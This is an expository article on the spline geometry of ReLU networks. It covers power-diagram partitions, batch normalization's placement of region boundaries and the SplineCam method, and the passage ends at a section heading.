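# Randall Balestriero's spline geometry of deep networks: power diagrams, batch normalization and SplineCam

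## How a network divides its input space, and the power diagram theorem of 2019

A deep neural network is a chain of layers. Each layer multiplies its input by a matrix, adds a constant vector and passes every number in the result through a simple nonlinear function. If that function consists of straight pieces, so does the network as a whole. The network then divides its input space into convex, flat-sided regions, which together form a partition, and applies a single affine map (a matrix multiplication plus a constant vector) within each region. For a classifier of 32-by-32-pixel colour photographs, the input space has 3,072 dimensions, one for each colour value of each pixel. A function that joins simple pieces is called a spline, so the study of these regions and their boundaries is called spline geometry.

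Randall Balestriero began this line of work at Rice University with Richard Baraniuk. In two 2018 papers, *A Spline Theory of Deep Networks* and *Mad Max*, they showed that the layers of many networks are splines of a particular kind, and they wrote down the affine map that applies in each region. Other researchers, including Guido Montúfar, Maithra Raghu and Boris Hanin, had bounded the number of regions, but much less was known about how the regions fit together. In 2019, Balestriero, Cosentino and colleagues derived a formula for this arrangement, layer by layer, in *The Geometry of Deep Networks*.

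### Units, layers and regions

The commonest component of such networks is the ReLU unit, short for rectified linear unit. It computes u = ⟨w, x⟩ + b, a weighted sum of its inputs plus an offset, and outputs u when u is positive and 0 otherwise. The output is thus the larger of two affine functions, u and the constant 0. A leaky ReLU puts a small multiple of u in place of the 0. The absolute value is the larger of u and −u, and max-pooling takes the largest of several inputs. One formula covers them all:

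z(x) = max over r = 1, …, R of (⟨A_r, x⟩ + B_r)

Here A_r is the slope of the r-th affine function and B_r its offset. A layer with K such units side by side is a max-affine spline operator, or MASO. Balestriero and Baraniuk showed in 2018 that every layer whose operations are piecewise affine and convex has this form.

Two inputs belong to the same region if, at every unit in the network, the same one of the unit's affine functions is largest for both. Within a region, every layer is an affine map, so the whole network is too, because a composition of affine maps is affine. The region is convex because fixing the largest function at each unit confines the input to one side of some flat boundary. The Jacobian, the matrix of derivatives of the network's outputs with respect to its inputs, is constant within a region and jumps across a boundary, while the output stays continuous. Smooth nonlinearities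 such as GELU, which many language models use, produce no such regions, and the theorems of 2019 do not cover them.

### Power diagrams

A Voronoi diagram assigns every point of a space to the nearest of a set of centres. A power diagram also gives each centre a weight, and it assigns the point x to the centre k with the smallest value of

‖x − μ_k‖² − rad_k

Raising a centre's weight enlarges its cell and shrinks the neighbouring cells. The boundaries between cells stay flat because the term ‖x‖² is the same for every centre and cancels when two centres are compared. With equal weights, the result is an ordinary Voronoi diagram.

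Balestriero and colleagues call μ_k the centroid of the cell and rad_k its radius. The name "radius" can mislead, because rad_k corresponds to the square of a sphere's radius in the standard definition, which Allevi, Martínez-Legaz and Riccardi use in *On the Basic Properties and the Structure of Power Cells* (2024). Here rad_k may be negative, which is not a problem because adding the same constant to every rad_k does not change any comparison.

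### The theorems, with a network worked by hand

Theorem 1 concerns a single unit. Its cells form a power diagram with centroids A_r and radii 2B_r + ‖A_r‖². One line of algebra is enough to check it:

‖x − A_r‖² − (2B_r + ‖A_r‖²) = ‖x‖² − 2(⟨A_r, x⟩ + B_r)

The smallest value on the left corresponds to the largest affine function on the right, which the unit outputs.

Theorem 2 extends this to a layer of K units. Each cell corresponds to a combination of winners, one per unit. The combination that maximises each unit separately also maximises the sum over units, and each combination's sum is an affine function, so the same algebra applies. The layer's partition is a power diagram with up to R^K cells. Each centroid is the sum of the K winning slopes, and each radius is twice the sum of the winning offsets plus the squared length of the centroid. A layer often cannot reach this bound. For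 example, three lines cut a plane into at most seven pieces, so three ReLU units with a two-dimensional input cannot produce all eight combinations.

For example, a layer might have two units, z1 = ReLU(x1 − 2) and z2 = ReLU(x2 − 2). When active, the first unit has slope (1, 0) and the second has slope (0, 1), both with offset −2. An inactive unit has zero slope and zero offset. For the input (3, 1), the four candidate cells compare as follows.

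| Active units | Centroid | Radius | Squared distance from (3, 1) | Squared distance minus radius |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| none | (0, 0) | 0 | 10 | 10 |
| z1 | (1, 0) | −3 | 5 | 8 |
| z2 | (0, 1) | −3 | 9 | 12 |
| both | (1, 1) | −6 | 4 | 10 |

The second cell has the smallest power distance, 8, so the input belongs to it. This matches the signs of the two units, since z1 = 3 − 2 is positive and therefore active, while z2 = 1 − 2 is negative and therefore inactive. Ordinary distance would have picked the wrong cell, because the nearest centroid is (1, 1).

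The winning centroid, (1, 0), lies outside its own cell, which consists of the points with x1 above 2 and x2 below 2. All four centroids are in the cell where neither unit is active. If the thresholds were ½ instead of 2, every radius would be zero, the diagram would be a Voronoi diagram and each centroid would lie in its own cell. Rescaling a unit can also move a centroid into its own cell. ReLU(5x1 − 10) becomes active at the same place as ReLU(x1 − 2), but it moves the second centroid from (1, 0) to (5, 0), which is inside the cell. The positions of the centroids therefore depend on the steepness of the layer's response as well as on the cells.

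Changing a weight to move one cell's centroid also moves others, because the centroids share slopes. The slope of z1 enters both (1, 0) and (1, 1), and in a large ReLU layer each unit's slope enters half of all the combinations. Balestriero and colleagues see this as a constraint on what would otherwise be an enormous number of independent affine maps.

Theorem 3 extends the result to deeper layers. Inside one cell of the first layer, that layer's output is Ax + b for a fixed matrix A and vector b. If a second-layer cell has centroid μ in the space of first-layer outputs, and its winning offsets add up to B, then in the original input space its centroid is Aᵀμ and its radius is ‖Aᵀμ‖² + 2⟨μ, b⟩ + 2B. The second layer thus divides each first-layer cell by a power diagram, which differs between neighbouring cells because A and b differ. Each further layer divides the existing cells in the same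 way, adding boundaries without removing any. The complete partition is generally made of nested power diagrams, one inside each cell left by the previous layers, rather than a single diagram. The formulas above are from the published version. In the May 2019 preprint, Balestriero and colleagues (2019) give the radii of the deeper layers with the opposite sign.

Adding a second-layer unit y = ReLU(z1 + z2 − ½) to the small network shows the subdivision. The boundary of y is the vertical line x1 = 2.5 where only z1 is active, the horizontal line x2 = 2.5 where only z2 is active, and the diagonal x1 + x2 = 4.5 where both are active. Where neither is active, the sum inside the ReLU is −½ everywhere, so there is no boundary. The three segments join into one line that bends at each first-layer boundary. In higher dimensions, such a bent surface is called a folded hyperplane. The second layer splits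 three of the four cells, giving seven regions.

### The centroid as a backward pass

The slopes that make up a centroid are derivatives, so the formula for a deep network shortens to something familiar. Let J be the Jacobian, at the input x, of the layers up to the one in question. The centroid of the cell that contains x is

μ_x = Jᵀ1

where 1 is a vector of ones. At (3, 1) the first layer of the worked network has a Jacobian with rows (1, 0) and (0, 0). The rows add up to (1, 0), the centroid in the table.

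Backpropagation, which computes gradients during training, computes products of a transposed Jacobian with a vector, so a single backward pass yields the centroid without writing out J. The identity also connects centroids to saliency maps, an older tool for inspecting image classifiers. A saliency map is the gradient of one unit's output with respect to the pixels, displayed as an image to show where the unit is sensitive. The centroid is the sum of the saliency maps of all the units in a layer. This sum loses information, because two units with opposite gradients cancel and regions with quite different Jacobians can share a centroid.

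Finding the cell that contains an input x takes little computation, for a related reason. In an arbitrary power diagram with R^K cells, a direct search compares x with every centroid. A MASO layer requires only the largest of R affine functions for each of its K units, because the units' maxima are independent of one another. For 100 ReLU units, that means 200 affine functions, half of them the constant 0, whereas a direct search could have to check 2¹⁰⁰ cells, about 10³⁰. Balestriero and colleagues describe the computation as growing with the logarithm of the number of cells, and they add it up over layers. This is the same computation as running the network forwards. They regard the saving as crucial because it lets networks use very fine partitions without slowing down.

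### How sharply a decision boundary bends

A classifier with two classes can have a single output f, with the decision boundary at f(x) = 0. In region r the output is ⟨α_r, x⟩ + β_r, so the boundary there, if the region contains any of it, is a flat piece perpendicular to α_r. In a three-layer network α_r is (A₂A₁)ᵀa, where A₁ and A₂ are the matrices in force in that region and a holds the weights of the last layer. Continuity forces the boundary to carry on into the neighbouring region r′, where its direction depends on α_r′. The angle θ between the two pieces satisfies

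cos θ = |⟨α_r, α_r′⟩| / (‖α_r‖ ‖α_r′‖)

With f = z1 + z2 − ½, the decision boundary is the bent line from the worked network. α is (1, 0) on the vertical segment and (1, 1) on the diagonal, so cos θ = 1/√2 and the line bends by 45 degrees.

The formula does not include the offsets β, and a constant that multiplies all the slopes cancels out. Balestriero and colleagues conclude that the size of a network's gradient, a common measure of its sensitivity, is not enough by itself to determine how curved the decision boundary is. They also studied two-layer networks whose first-layer weight vectors are at right angles to each other. With ReLU units, the boundary bends most where few units are active. If the weights are equal, for example, going from one active unit to two turns α by 45 degrees, while going from nine to ten turns it by 18. If the units take absolute values, the bend does not depend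 on the state of the other units.

### Experiments on images

The experiments used CIFAR-10, a standard collection of 32-by-32 colour photographs in ten classes. For one picture of a horse, Balestriero and colleagues computed the centroid of its cell after each of nine layers, in a convolutional network and in a ResNet (a convolutional network with shortcut connections), before and after training. The centroids looked less like a horse with depth, and the resemblance faded sooner in the trained networks. Balestriero and colleagues explain that the radii come to dominate and push the centroids out of their cells, as happens in the small network with thresholds of 2. This describes the drift more than it accounts for it, because the radius formula contains the squared length of the centroid. The theorems don't require the centroid, which is a sum of gradients, to resemble the input.

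A second experiment measured the distance from each image to the nearest wall of its cell. This distance has a closed form, which is the absolute value of a unit's output before the nonlinearity divided by the length of that output's gradient with respect to the input, minimized over all units. In the worked network, the point (3, 1) is at distance 1 from each first-layer wall and ½ from the wall of y, so its distance to the nearest wall is ½.

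On CIFAR-10, training increased the number of images close to a boundary between regions. In a fully connected network, every layer placed boundaries near the training images. In a small convolutional network, the distances from images to the nearest boundary were much shorter, but deeper layers did not shorten them further. The change through training seems to have been modest. Balestriero and colleagues report it without qualification in the published paper, but in the preprint they wrote that training "slightly impacts those distances" and that learning mainly shapes the regions in other ways. Shorter distances at deeper layers would also be poor evidence of learning, because extra layers only add boundaries, so the nearest one can never get farther away.

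In the preprint's experiments on various datasets, with standard networks at or near the best accuracy of the time, no region held more than one image at any point from initialisation to the end of training. Several images shared a region only when the researchers made the network drastically smaller, and then only in the partition of its first layers. The regions of a full-sized network therefore don't group similar photographs together. Two images in different regions may still agree on most of their active units, though, and the pattern of agreement can carry a good deal of information. In work on recurrent networks that the 2019 paper cites, Zichao Wang, Balestriero and Baraniuk found that knowing an input's region was enough for high performance.

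### The reviewers' objections

The machine learning conference NeurIPS accepted *The Geometry of Deep Networks* in 2019 and published the paper's three anonymous reviews. The first reviewer thought it obvious that ReLU networks divide their inputs into convex polytopes, and asked what the language of power diagrams added and how the paper differed from those of 2018. The second thought the use of power diagrams seemed new, but found the fading horse counter-intuitive and wanted an analysis of training, which the paper lacked. The third called the propositions "not fundamentally new" and the results "very preliminary", but expected much later work to start from them and was surprised that no one had studied the matter thoroughly before. The meta-reviewer urged developing further consequences of the construction if the paper was rejected.

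In the published version, Balestriero and colleagues reply most directly on novelty. They write that the 2018 papers dealt with the affine maps and measured some properties of the regions, but did not examine how the regions are arranged or how successive layers build them up. They say the power diagram adds explicit formulas for the cells, centroids that backpropagation can compute, and the expression for the decision boundary.

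The third reviewer is largely right that the mathematics is not new. The result for a single unit comes from rearranging squared terms, and the preprint's appendix credits the underlying correspondence between spheres and planes to Franz Aurenhammer, who surveyed power diagrams in 1987. Depth adds little beyond a matrix product. However, the application to whole networks appears to have been new.

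The first reviewer's question is harder to answer. A power diagram is more specific than a partition into convex pieces, since some divisions of a plane into convex polygons can't be produced by any choice of centroids and weights. But a ReLU layer already had an even more specific description, in which K hyperplanes, one per unit, determine every cell. The power diagram needs a centroid and a radius for each of up to 2^K cells. The formulas for the distance to a wall and for the bend of the decision boundary don't use centroids either, and follow from the network being affine on each region. The theorem's added contribution is the centroid, a vector for each region that is the same size as the input and can be computed with a backward pass. Later papers use these centroids; *GrokAlign* (2025), for instance, uses their alignment with the training data to follow a network through the stages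 of its training.

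## Batch normalization as a way of moving region boundaries towards the data

The 2019 theorems describe the regions of a network with given weights. They don't cover how training positions the region boundaries, which a NeurIPS reviewer had wanted analysed. Balestriero and Baraniuk took up part of that question in *Batch Normalization Explained* (2022), which analyses batch normalization, a standard component of image classifiers that repositions the boundaries at every training step.

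Networks usually train on mini-batches, small groups of examples that the network processes together. Batch normalization standardizes each unit's weighted sum over the mini-batch. For a unit with weight vector w, let μ be the mean of ⟨w, x⟩ over the mini-batch and σ its standard deviation. The unit then outputs

z(x) = ReLU(γ(⟨w, x⟩ − μ)/σ + β)

Training adjusts the scale γ, which starts at 1, and the shift β, which starts at 0. In practice, a small constant added to the variance prevents division by zero. The unit's ordinary offset b has no effect, because adding b to every weighted sum also adds b to μ, and the two cancel.

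Sergey Ioffe and Christian Szegedy introduced the method in *Batch Normalization* (2015). According to IEEE's *Batch normalization*, they reported that a large image classifier needed about one-fourteenth as many training steps to reach the same accuracy, and the technique is still standard in convolutional networks. After training, fixed averages replace μ and σ, so the normalization becomes an affine map and the network stays piecewise affine. The same is true during training for any single mini-batch if its statistics are held fixed.

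### Where the batch mean puts a boundary

When β is 0, the unit's boundary is the hyperplane ⟨w, x⟩ = μ. An example x_i lies at distance |⟨w, x_i⟩ − m| / ‖w‖ from the hyperplane ⟨w, x⟩ = m. The average squared distance over the mini-batch is smallest when m is the mean of the weighted sums, μ. With the weights fixed, batch normalization therefore places each hyperplane as close as possible to the mini-batch in average squared distance. This is the central result of the 2022 paper. Because the calculation uses no labels or loss function, Balestriero and Baraniuk describe batch normalization as a form of unsupervised learning.

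Suppose three examples have first coordinates 1, 2 and 6, and the hyperplane is x1 = μ. When μ is the mean, 3, the squared distances from the examples to the hyperplane are 4, 1 and 9, and their average is 14/3. When μ = 0, they are 1, 4 and 36, and their average is 41/3. The averages differ by 9, the square of the distance between the two hyperplanes.

The example closest to 3 is one unit away, so the average distance to a boundary can be small even when no example is right beside it. If the data form two equal clusters, the mean falls in the gap between them, which may be a useful place for a boundary. Riedi, Balestriero and Baraniuk (2026), in *The Provable Unsupervised Learning Rule Known as Batch Normalization*, prove that randomly oriented hyperplanes through the mini-batch mean separate low-dimensional clusters with high probability.

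### The batch deviation and deeper layers

At initialization, the boundary is ⟨w, x⟩ = μ, so the standard deviation σ does not affect the position of its own layer's boundaries. Once training has changed β, the boundary becomes ⟨w, x⟩ = μ − βσ/γ, and the learned shift is measured in units of σ.

Dividing by σ directly affects later layers, because they receive the rescaled outputs. In the small network of the previous section, the first layer had units ReLU(x1 − 2) and ReLU(x2 − 2), and a second-layer unit had its boundary where their sum was ½. Dividing the first unit's weighted sum by σ = 2 does not move the line x1 = 2, but it moves the vertical segment of the second-layer boundary from x1 = 2.5 to x1 = 3 and changes the normal vector of the slanted segment from (1, 1) to (½, 1). The second-layer boundary now bends by about 63 degrees at one corner and 27 at the other, instead of 45 at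 both.

For a deeper layer, the mean minimizes distance in feature space, the space of the previous layer's outputs. Theorem 2 of the 2022 paper is meant to extend this result to the input space. According to the theorem, if one of two parallel hyperplanes is nearer to an example in feature space, its folded hyperplane is also nearer in input space.

This is true when both hyperplanes lie on the same side of the example. Along a straight line from the example to the farther boundary, the unit's weighted sum changes continuously, so it must reach the value that defines the nearer boundary first. When the hyperplanes lie on opposite sides, the implication can fail. For example, a network might have a single input x, first-layer units z1 = ReLU(x) and z2 = ReLU(−x), and the boundary z1 − 10·z2 = c. At x = 0 both features are zero, and the hyperplane with c = 1 is half as far away in feature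 space as the one with c = −2. In input space, the first boundary is at x = 1 and the second is at x = −0.2, one fifth as far away.

The failure matters because there are normally examples on both sides of the mean. If the same network has two training inputs, −1 and 1, the weighted sums are −10 and 1, with a mean of −4.5. Batch normalization puts the boundary at x = −0.45, where the average squared distance in input space is about 1.2, compared with 1 for a boundary at x = 0. Balestriero, Humayun and Baraniuk write in their overview *On the Geometry of Deep Learning* (2024) that batch normalization minimizes this distance for each layer's partition of the input space. This holds exactly for the first layer but is only a tendency for deeper ones.

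### The experiments of 2022

One experiment, reproduced in the overview, used an untrained 11-layer network with two inputs and 50 data points arranged in a star. With all offsets at zero, the region boundaries did not align with the data. Random offsets scattered them across the plane, including where there was no data. Batch normalization concentrated the boundaries of layers 3, 7 and 11 around the star. Balestriero and Baraniuk also counted the boundaries near 100 CIFAR images and near 100 random images in an untrained ResNet9, and found that batch normalization concentrated them around the CIFAR images. Both experiments support the view that batch normalization tends to move boundaries towards the data in deep networks, although the theorem does not guarantee it.

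To test whether this placement of the boundaries helps learning, they initialized an image classifier with batch statistics and then trained it without batch normalization. It did better than the same classifier with an ordinary initialization, and they attribute this to a partition that already fits the data. But the improvement could also come from the scale of the signal, because the initial statistics include σ as well as μ. Bjorck, Gomes and colleagues (2018), in *Understanding Batch Normalization*, had found that activations can grow uncontrollably with depth in networks without normalization, and dividing by σ at the start would counteract that wherever the boundaries lie. Initializing one network with μ alone and another with σ alone would help separate the two effects.

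The 2022 paper gives another reason for the benefit. Each mini-batch has slightly different statistics, so the boundaries jitter during training. With 64 independently drawn examples, the standard deviation of μ is about one eighth of the unit's own standard deviation. Balestriero and Baraniuk compare this jitter to dropout, which randomly switches units off during training, and argue that the jitter widens the margin between the training examples and the decision boundary. Adding more noise raised test accuracy from 93.34% to 93.68% on CIFAR-10, from 72.22% to 72.74% on CIFAR-100 (similar photographs in 100 classes) and from 96.16% to 96.41% on SVHN (photographs of house numbers). These gains are small and are only indirect evidence about the margin, since noise can also reduce overfitting in other ways. Measuring the distance from the examples to the decision boundary, with and without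 the noise, would test the claim directly.

### Counting regions after training

In *Training-Time Batch Normalization Reshapes Local Partition Geometry in Piecewise-Affine Networks*, Qi, Wei and colleagues (2026) extended the analysis to trained networks with learned γ and β. They trained matched networks on three sets of 200 points in the plane and counted every region inside a square around the data's mean. The table gives the averages over ten runs.

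| Data | Hidden layers | Regions without batch normalization | Regions with batch normalization |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gaussian Quantiles | 1 of 128 units | 2,238 | 6,552 |
| Two Moons | 1 of 128 units | 3,968 | 6,784 |
| Random Uniform | 1 of 128 units | 2,953 | 5,830 |
| Gaussian Quantiles | 3 of 128 units | 29,351 | 161,100 |
| Two Moons | 3 of 64 units | 5,868 | 30,434 |
| Random Uniform | 5 of 32 units | 2,617 | 38,255 |

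In the single-layer networks of 128 units, at least 95% of the difference comes from additional crossings between lines inside the square, rather than from more lines entering it. At initialization, β is 0, so every hyperplane in a layer passes through the mean of the mini-batch. In the plane, 128 lines that all meet at one point make only 256 regions, while 128 lines in general position can make 8,257. Small differences in the learned shifts are enough to make nearly every pair of lines cross at a different point, still close to the mean.

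At initialization, batch normalization therefore moves region boundaries close to the data without finely dividing the space around it. This result also qualifies a remark in *On the Geometry of Deep Learning* that the learned scale and shift have a limited effect compared with μ and σ. They may have little effect on the average distance from the boundaries to the data, but the shifts greatly affect the number of regions.

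Counting all the regions is infeasible for images, so Qi and colleagues measured the fraction of a layer's hyperplanes that pass through a box around the mean of its inputs, using MNIST, CIFAR-10 and TinyImageNet. In each of three hidden layers, this fraction was at least as large with batch normalization as without it for every box radius from 0.01 upwards. This is weaker evidence about the space around actual images, because the mean of a set of photographs is a blur that can be far from any of them, and in deeper layers the comparison also depends on the scale of each network's features. Qi and colleagues also found more regions with batch normalization on two-dimensional slices. They do not prove that training with batch normalization must produce more regions, which would require a theory of how γ and β change during training. They present the geometry as a complement to explanations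 based on optimization.

Having more boundaries near the training examples may not always be desirable. *On the Geometry of Deep Learning* suggests that batch normalization competes with grokking, an improvement late in training during which boundaries move away from the examples. *Deep Networks Always Grok and Here is Why* (2024) includes runs with and without batch normalization.

### The loss-smoothing account

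The main rival explanation concerns the loss, the measure of error that training reduces. Ioffe and Szegedy had thought that batch normalization helped by stabilizing the distribution of each layer's inputs. Santurkar, Tsipras and colleagues (2018) tested this in *How Does Batch Normalization Help Optimization?* with VGG, a convolutional network, on CIFAR-10. After the normalization, they added random noise whose mean and variance changed at every step, and the network trained almost as well as before. It also trained better than a network without batch normalization, even though its distributions were less stable.

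They proposed that batch normalization makes the loss change more smoothly as the weights change. The gradient then stays reliable over a longer step, so training can go faster. They measured how much the gradient changed along its own direction, and early in training this differed by nearly two orders of magnitude between networks with and without batch normalization. Bjorck and colleagues reached the compatible conclusion that the main benefit is allowing larger learning rates, which they credit with both the faster convergence and the better generalization. The smoothing depends on certain conditions, however. *The Modern Mathematics of Deep Learning* (2021) derives a considerable reduction in the gradient when, for example, γ is smaller than the batch deviation.

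The noise experiment is also relevant to the geometric account, although it was designed for another purpose. Adding noise with a nonzero mean before the ReLU moves a unit's boundary away from the batch mean by an amount that changes at every step. Training hardly suffered, so the exact least-squares position can't be essential. An approximate position might still be essential, because the noise shifts the boundary relative to standardized values, and the same noise stopped a network without batch normalization from training at all.

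Santurkar and colleagues also replaced σ with other measures of size and obtained similar performance and smoothing, which they took as a sign that the benefit is not specific to batch normalization. But all of these variants still subtract the batch mean, so they place the boundaries in the same way, and their success is consistent with either explanation.

Riedi and colleagues object that smoothing can't explain why batch normalization still helps architectures that already optimize well, and they consider it unsettled why the method works. The smoothing and geometric accounts are compatible, since moving a region boundary also changes the loss. The evidence that smoothing and larger learning rates explain faster training is more direct, because those experiments measured the optimization itself. Work on the geometric account has established where batch normalization moves the boundaries,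 at least in the first layer, but not how much of the improvement in accuracy comes from moving them.

### Why layer normalization does not fit

Transformers, the networks behind language models, commonly use layer normalization instead. Its formula, which *Revisiting Padded Transformer Expressivity* (2026) gives in the standard form, looks almost the same:

ν(x) = (x − m(x)) / √(s²(x) + ε)

Here m(x) and s²(x) are the mean and variance of the coordinates of the single input x, and ε is a small constant. Subtracting m(x) is a linear operation, but dividing by a quantity that depends on x is not. *On the Nonlinearity of Layer Normalization* (2024) shows that a network of linear layers with layer normalization between them is nonlinear even without ReLU. *Attention is a smoothed cubic spline* (2024), which describes transformers using more general splines, omits layer normalization because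 the nonlinearity of layer normalization does not fit that framework.

The boundaries also change shape. A unit that receives ν(x) and has an offset b switches where ⟨w, x − m(x)⟩ = −b·√(s²(x) + ε). Only the left side is linear in x, so the boundary is curved unless b is zero. Nothing moves the boundary towards the data, since m(x) does not depend on other examples. Transformers still train well, so training can succeed without placing boundaries at the batch mean.

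Part of the spline picture may still hold with RMSNorm, a variant that divides by the root mean square of the coordinates without subtracting their mean. *Laguerre Geometry for Interpreting Large Language Models* (2026) considers a transformer that processes a single token (a word or piece of a word), which makes its attention step affine, and argues that RMSNorm preserves the regions formed by the preceding computations. That is correct, because rescaling a layer's output can't change which units were active earlier. But RMSNorm can still bend the boundaries of later layers. Even without offsets, when a shortcut connection adds the original input to the output of a normalized layer, the two terms are scaled differently, so the next layer's boundaries are generally curved in the input space.

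## SplineCam: computing the regions exactly on a slice

Computing every region of an image classifier is infeasible. In 2018, Thiago Serra and colleagues counted the regions of a handwritten-digit network with 784 inputs and only 22 hidden units. It had millions of regions, and counting them took tens of hours on a server, according to Berzins (2023) in *Polyhedral Complex Extraction from ReLU Networks using Edge Subdivision*.

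*SplineCam* (Humayun, Balestriero and colleagues, 2023) made the problem manageable by computing the regions only on a slice, a bounded, flat, two-dimensional piece of the input space. Because each region is convex, a plane either misses it or intersects it in a single piece, so the number of pieces on the slice equals the number of regions the slice meets. The method uses the units' hyperplanes directly, not the centroids of the 2019 theorems.

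### The algorithm

The user first chooses a slice, often a square in the plane through three images. If p is a point on the plane and u and v are perpendicular unit vectors along it, every point of the slice has the form x = p + s·u + t·v. A first-layer unit with weights w and offset b then switches where

s⟨w, u⟩ + t⟨w, v⟩ + ⟨w, p⟩ + b = 0

This is a line in the coordinates s and t, however many pixels the images have.

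SplineCam turns these lines into a graph. It finds every point where two lines cross or where a line meets the edge of the slice, sorts the points along each line and joins neighbouring ones. The faces of the graph are the regions of the first layer.

The program finds the faces with breadth-first search, which explores a graph outwards from one vertex and so finds shortest paths. It starts from an edge on the rim of the slice and finds the shortest path between its ends that avoids the edge itself. The path and the edge together enclose a face. Each inner edge on the path then becomes the starting point for the face on its other side. The search may use an inner edge twice, once in each direction, and a rim edge only once.

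Next, the program runs a point from the middle of each face through the layer to see which units are active. That determines the region's affine map, Ax + c. A second-layer unit with weights w′ and offset b′ has its boundary in that region where

⟨w′, Ax + c⟩ + b′ = 0

Within each face, a hyperplane from a deeper layer also corresponds to a line on the slice. SplineCam finds this line by pulling the hyperplane back to the input, a step Humayun and colleagues call back-projection. The program then cuts each face along the lines that cross it, using the same graph procedure, and continues layer by layer. In a two-class network, it pulls back the last unit's hyperplane in the same way, and the resulting line segments form the decision boundary.

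For the small network with z1 = ReLU(x1 − 2) and z2 = ReLU(x2 − 2), the slice can be the square from 0 to 4 in both coordinates. The first layer cuts this square into four cells. If the final unit is z1 + z2 − 1, the second step gives the following lines.

| Active units | First-layer output | Pulled-back line | Segment inside the cell |
|---|---|---|---|
| none | (0, 0) | none, since the final unit is −1 throughout | none |
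| z1 | (x1 − 2, 0) | x1 = 3 | (3, 0) to (3, 2) |
| both | (x1 − 2, x2 − 2) | x1 + x2 = 5 | (3, 2) to (2, 3) |
| z2 | (0, x2 − 2) | x2 = 3 | (2, 3) to (0, 3) |

The three segments join to form the decision boundary. As with the similar unit in the first section, there are seven regions, and the boundary bends by 45 degrees at each corner.

The seven regions have 28 corners between them, an average of four. Cutting a polygon in two adds one region and four corners, so a partition that starts from a square keeps an average of exactly four unless a cut passes through an existing corner. Humayun and colleagues report an average of 4 for all the trained networks in their main comparison and note that it does not depend on architecture or dataset. This average follows from the arithmetic of cutting polygons, so it gives no information about the networks. Gaines and Bi (2026), in *Characterizing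 the Discrete Geometry of ReLU Networks*, proved a general version for fully connected ReLU networks. For almost all weights, and at any width and depth, the regions of a d-dimensional input space have at most 2d faces on average.

### What it costs

With n lines, the numbers of crossings, edges and faces grow at most as n². A thousand lines can make at most 500,501 faces. For an untrained one-layer network of width 1,000, SplineCam found 132,569 regions on a square slice, about a quarter of that maximum, since many pairs of lines cross outside the square. According to the supplement to *SplineCam*, all the paper's timings used eight NVIDIA Quadro RTX 8000 graphics cards and two Intel Xeon Gold 5220R processors.

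| Network | Regions on the slice | Time | Regions per second |
|---|---|---|---|
| One layer of width 1,000, with 8,002 inputs | 132,569 | 134 seconds | about 990 |
| Convolutional cat classifier, three slices | 60,455 to 119,895 | 5 to 14 minutes | about 140 to 200 |
| VGG16, with 138 million parameters | about 1,000 | about 7 minutes | about 2.4 |

The program took about 400 times longer per region on VGG16 than on the one-layer network, so the number of regions predicts the running time poorly. Each region of a deep network needs a new affine map at every layer, and the matrices for convolutional layers are very large, so the program stores them in sparse form to save memory. Graphics cards speed up the linear algebra, but the search for faces runs on a single processor thread unless the user distributes the regions across several.

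For VGG11, a shallower relative of VGG16, the computation time grew roughly in proportion to the area of the slice. A user can therefore study a small neighbourhood of one image in a big network, or a wide slice of a small network, but a wide slice of a big network quickly becomes slow to compute.

### Fully connected and convolutional networks

Humayun and colleagues compared fully connected and convolutional classifiers on MNIST (handwritten digits) and Fashion-MNIST (pictures of clothing). The fully connected networks had 44,860 parameters and the convolutional ones had 39,780. On MNIST, the slice contained 318 regions for the fully connected network and 8,814 for the convolutional one. On Fashion-MNIST, the counts were 1,364 and 28,222.

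For each dataset, both networks were supposed to share one slice, so the number of regions times their average area should be the same for both. On MNIST the product is 0.10 for both networks, but on Fashion-MNIST it is 0.68 for the fully connected network and 1.00 for the convolutional one. Either the slices differed in size or one of the published figures is wrong. The convolutional network has the finer partition either way, since it has about 21 times as many regions on Fashion-MNIST and their average area is about 1/14 as large.

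Humayun and colleagues attribute the difference to convolutional layers reusing their weights. One filter acts at many positions in the image, and each position is a separate unit with its own boundary. The fully connected network had 150 hidden units, while a single filter can supply several hundred on a 28-by-28-pixel image. The networks were matched by parameter count, so they had very different numbers of units. Testing whether convolution has any further effect on the regions would require comparing networks with equal numbers of units.

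### Data augmentation and training

Data augmentation means training on altered copies of the images, such as shifted or mirrored ones. To see how it changes the partition, Humayun and colleagues trained VGG11 and VGG16 with and without it on TinyImageNet, a collection of small photographs in 200 classes. They then computed the regions on randomly oriented slices around 90 test images, which took about seven minutes per image for VGG11. Augmentation made these regions clearly smaller and more numerous in VGG11, but the effect was much weaker in VGG16.

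The SplineCam paper interprets the denser partition as a sign of better generalization, but its results give limited support for this. The two networks trained with augmentation both reached about 51% accuracy, although VGG16 had more regions than VGG11. The paper also doesn't report how accurate the networks were without augmentation.

The supplement also tracks the regions during training. In convolutional networks trained on CIFAR-10, the average region around 25 training and 25 test images shrank over 100 epochs (passes through the training data). At the end, it was still smaller than the average region around five random points. This agrees with the 2019 finding that training brings boundaries closer to the images. In fully connected networks trained on MNIST, however, the regions were smallest after the first epoch, then grew and slowly shrank again.

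Another experiment used a five-layer convolutional network that distinguishes tabby cats from Egyptian cats. Humayun and colleagues drew its decision boundary on two slices after 50, 100, 150, 200 and 300 epochs. The boundary changed little between epochs 50 and 100, but by epoch 150 it had moved abruptly on both slices and left one of them altogether. According to the project page, it then slowly recovered on that slice and stayed roughly where it was on the other. A boundary that leaves a slice may still lie close to the same images in other directions. The figures cover a single network and do not give its accuracy at the five stages, so it is unclear whether the jump affected classification.

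### Learned surfaces and positional encoding

Some networks take coordinates as input and learn a shape or a picture, so a slice can show most or all of their input space. For example, a network can learn a signed distance function, which gives the distance to a surface, positive on one side and negative on the other. The surface is where the output is zero, so SplineCam finds it the same way it finds a decision boundary.

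Humayun and colleagues trained two identical networks, one on a simple outline and the other on a complicated outline from the same picture. The network trained on the complicated outline had a much finer partition. In a network trained on a three-dimensional model of a rabbit, the final unit defines the surface, but many units in the deeper layers also had boundaries near it, so several layers contribute to its curvature.

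They also examined positional encoding, which replaces each coordinate with periodic functions of it and helps such networks learn fine detail faster. Sines and cosines are not piecewise affine, so they used approximations with five straight pieces per period, which had almost no effect on performance. Without the encoding, all ten first-layer boundaries crossed the picture, but only four of the ten in the last layer did. With it, some units' boundaries repeated across the picture, so the same number of units produced many more regions. Humayun and colleagues suggest that this reuse of units may explain the faster learning. They did not test this explanation, which could be done by varying the number of repeats and measuring training speed.

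### What "exact" covers

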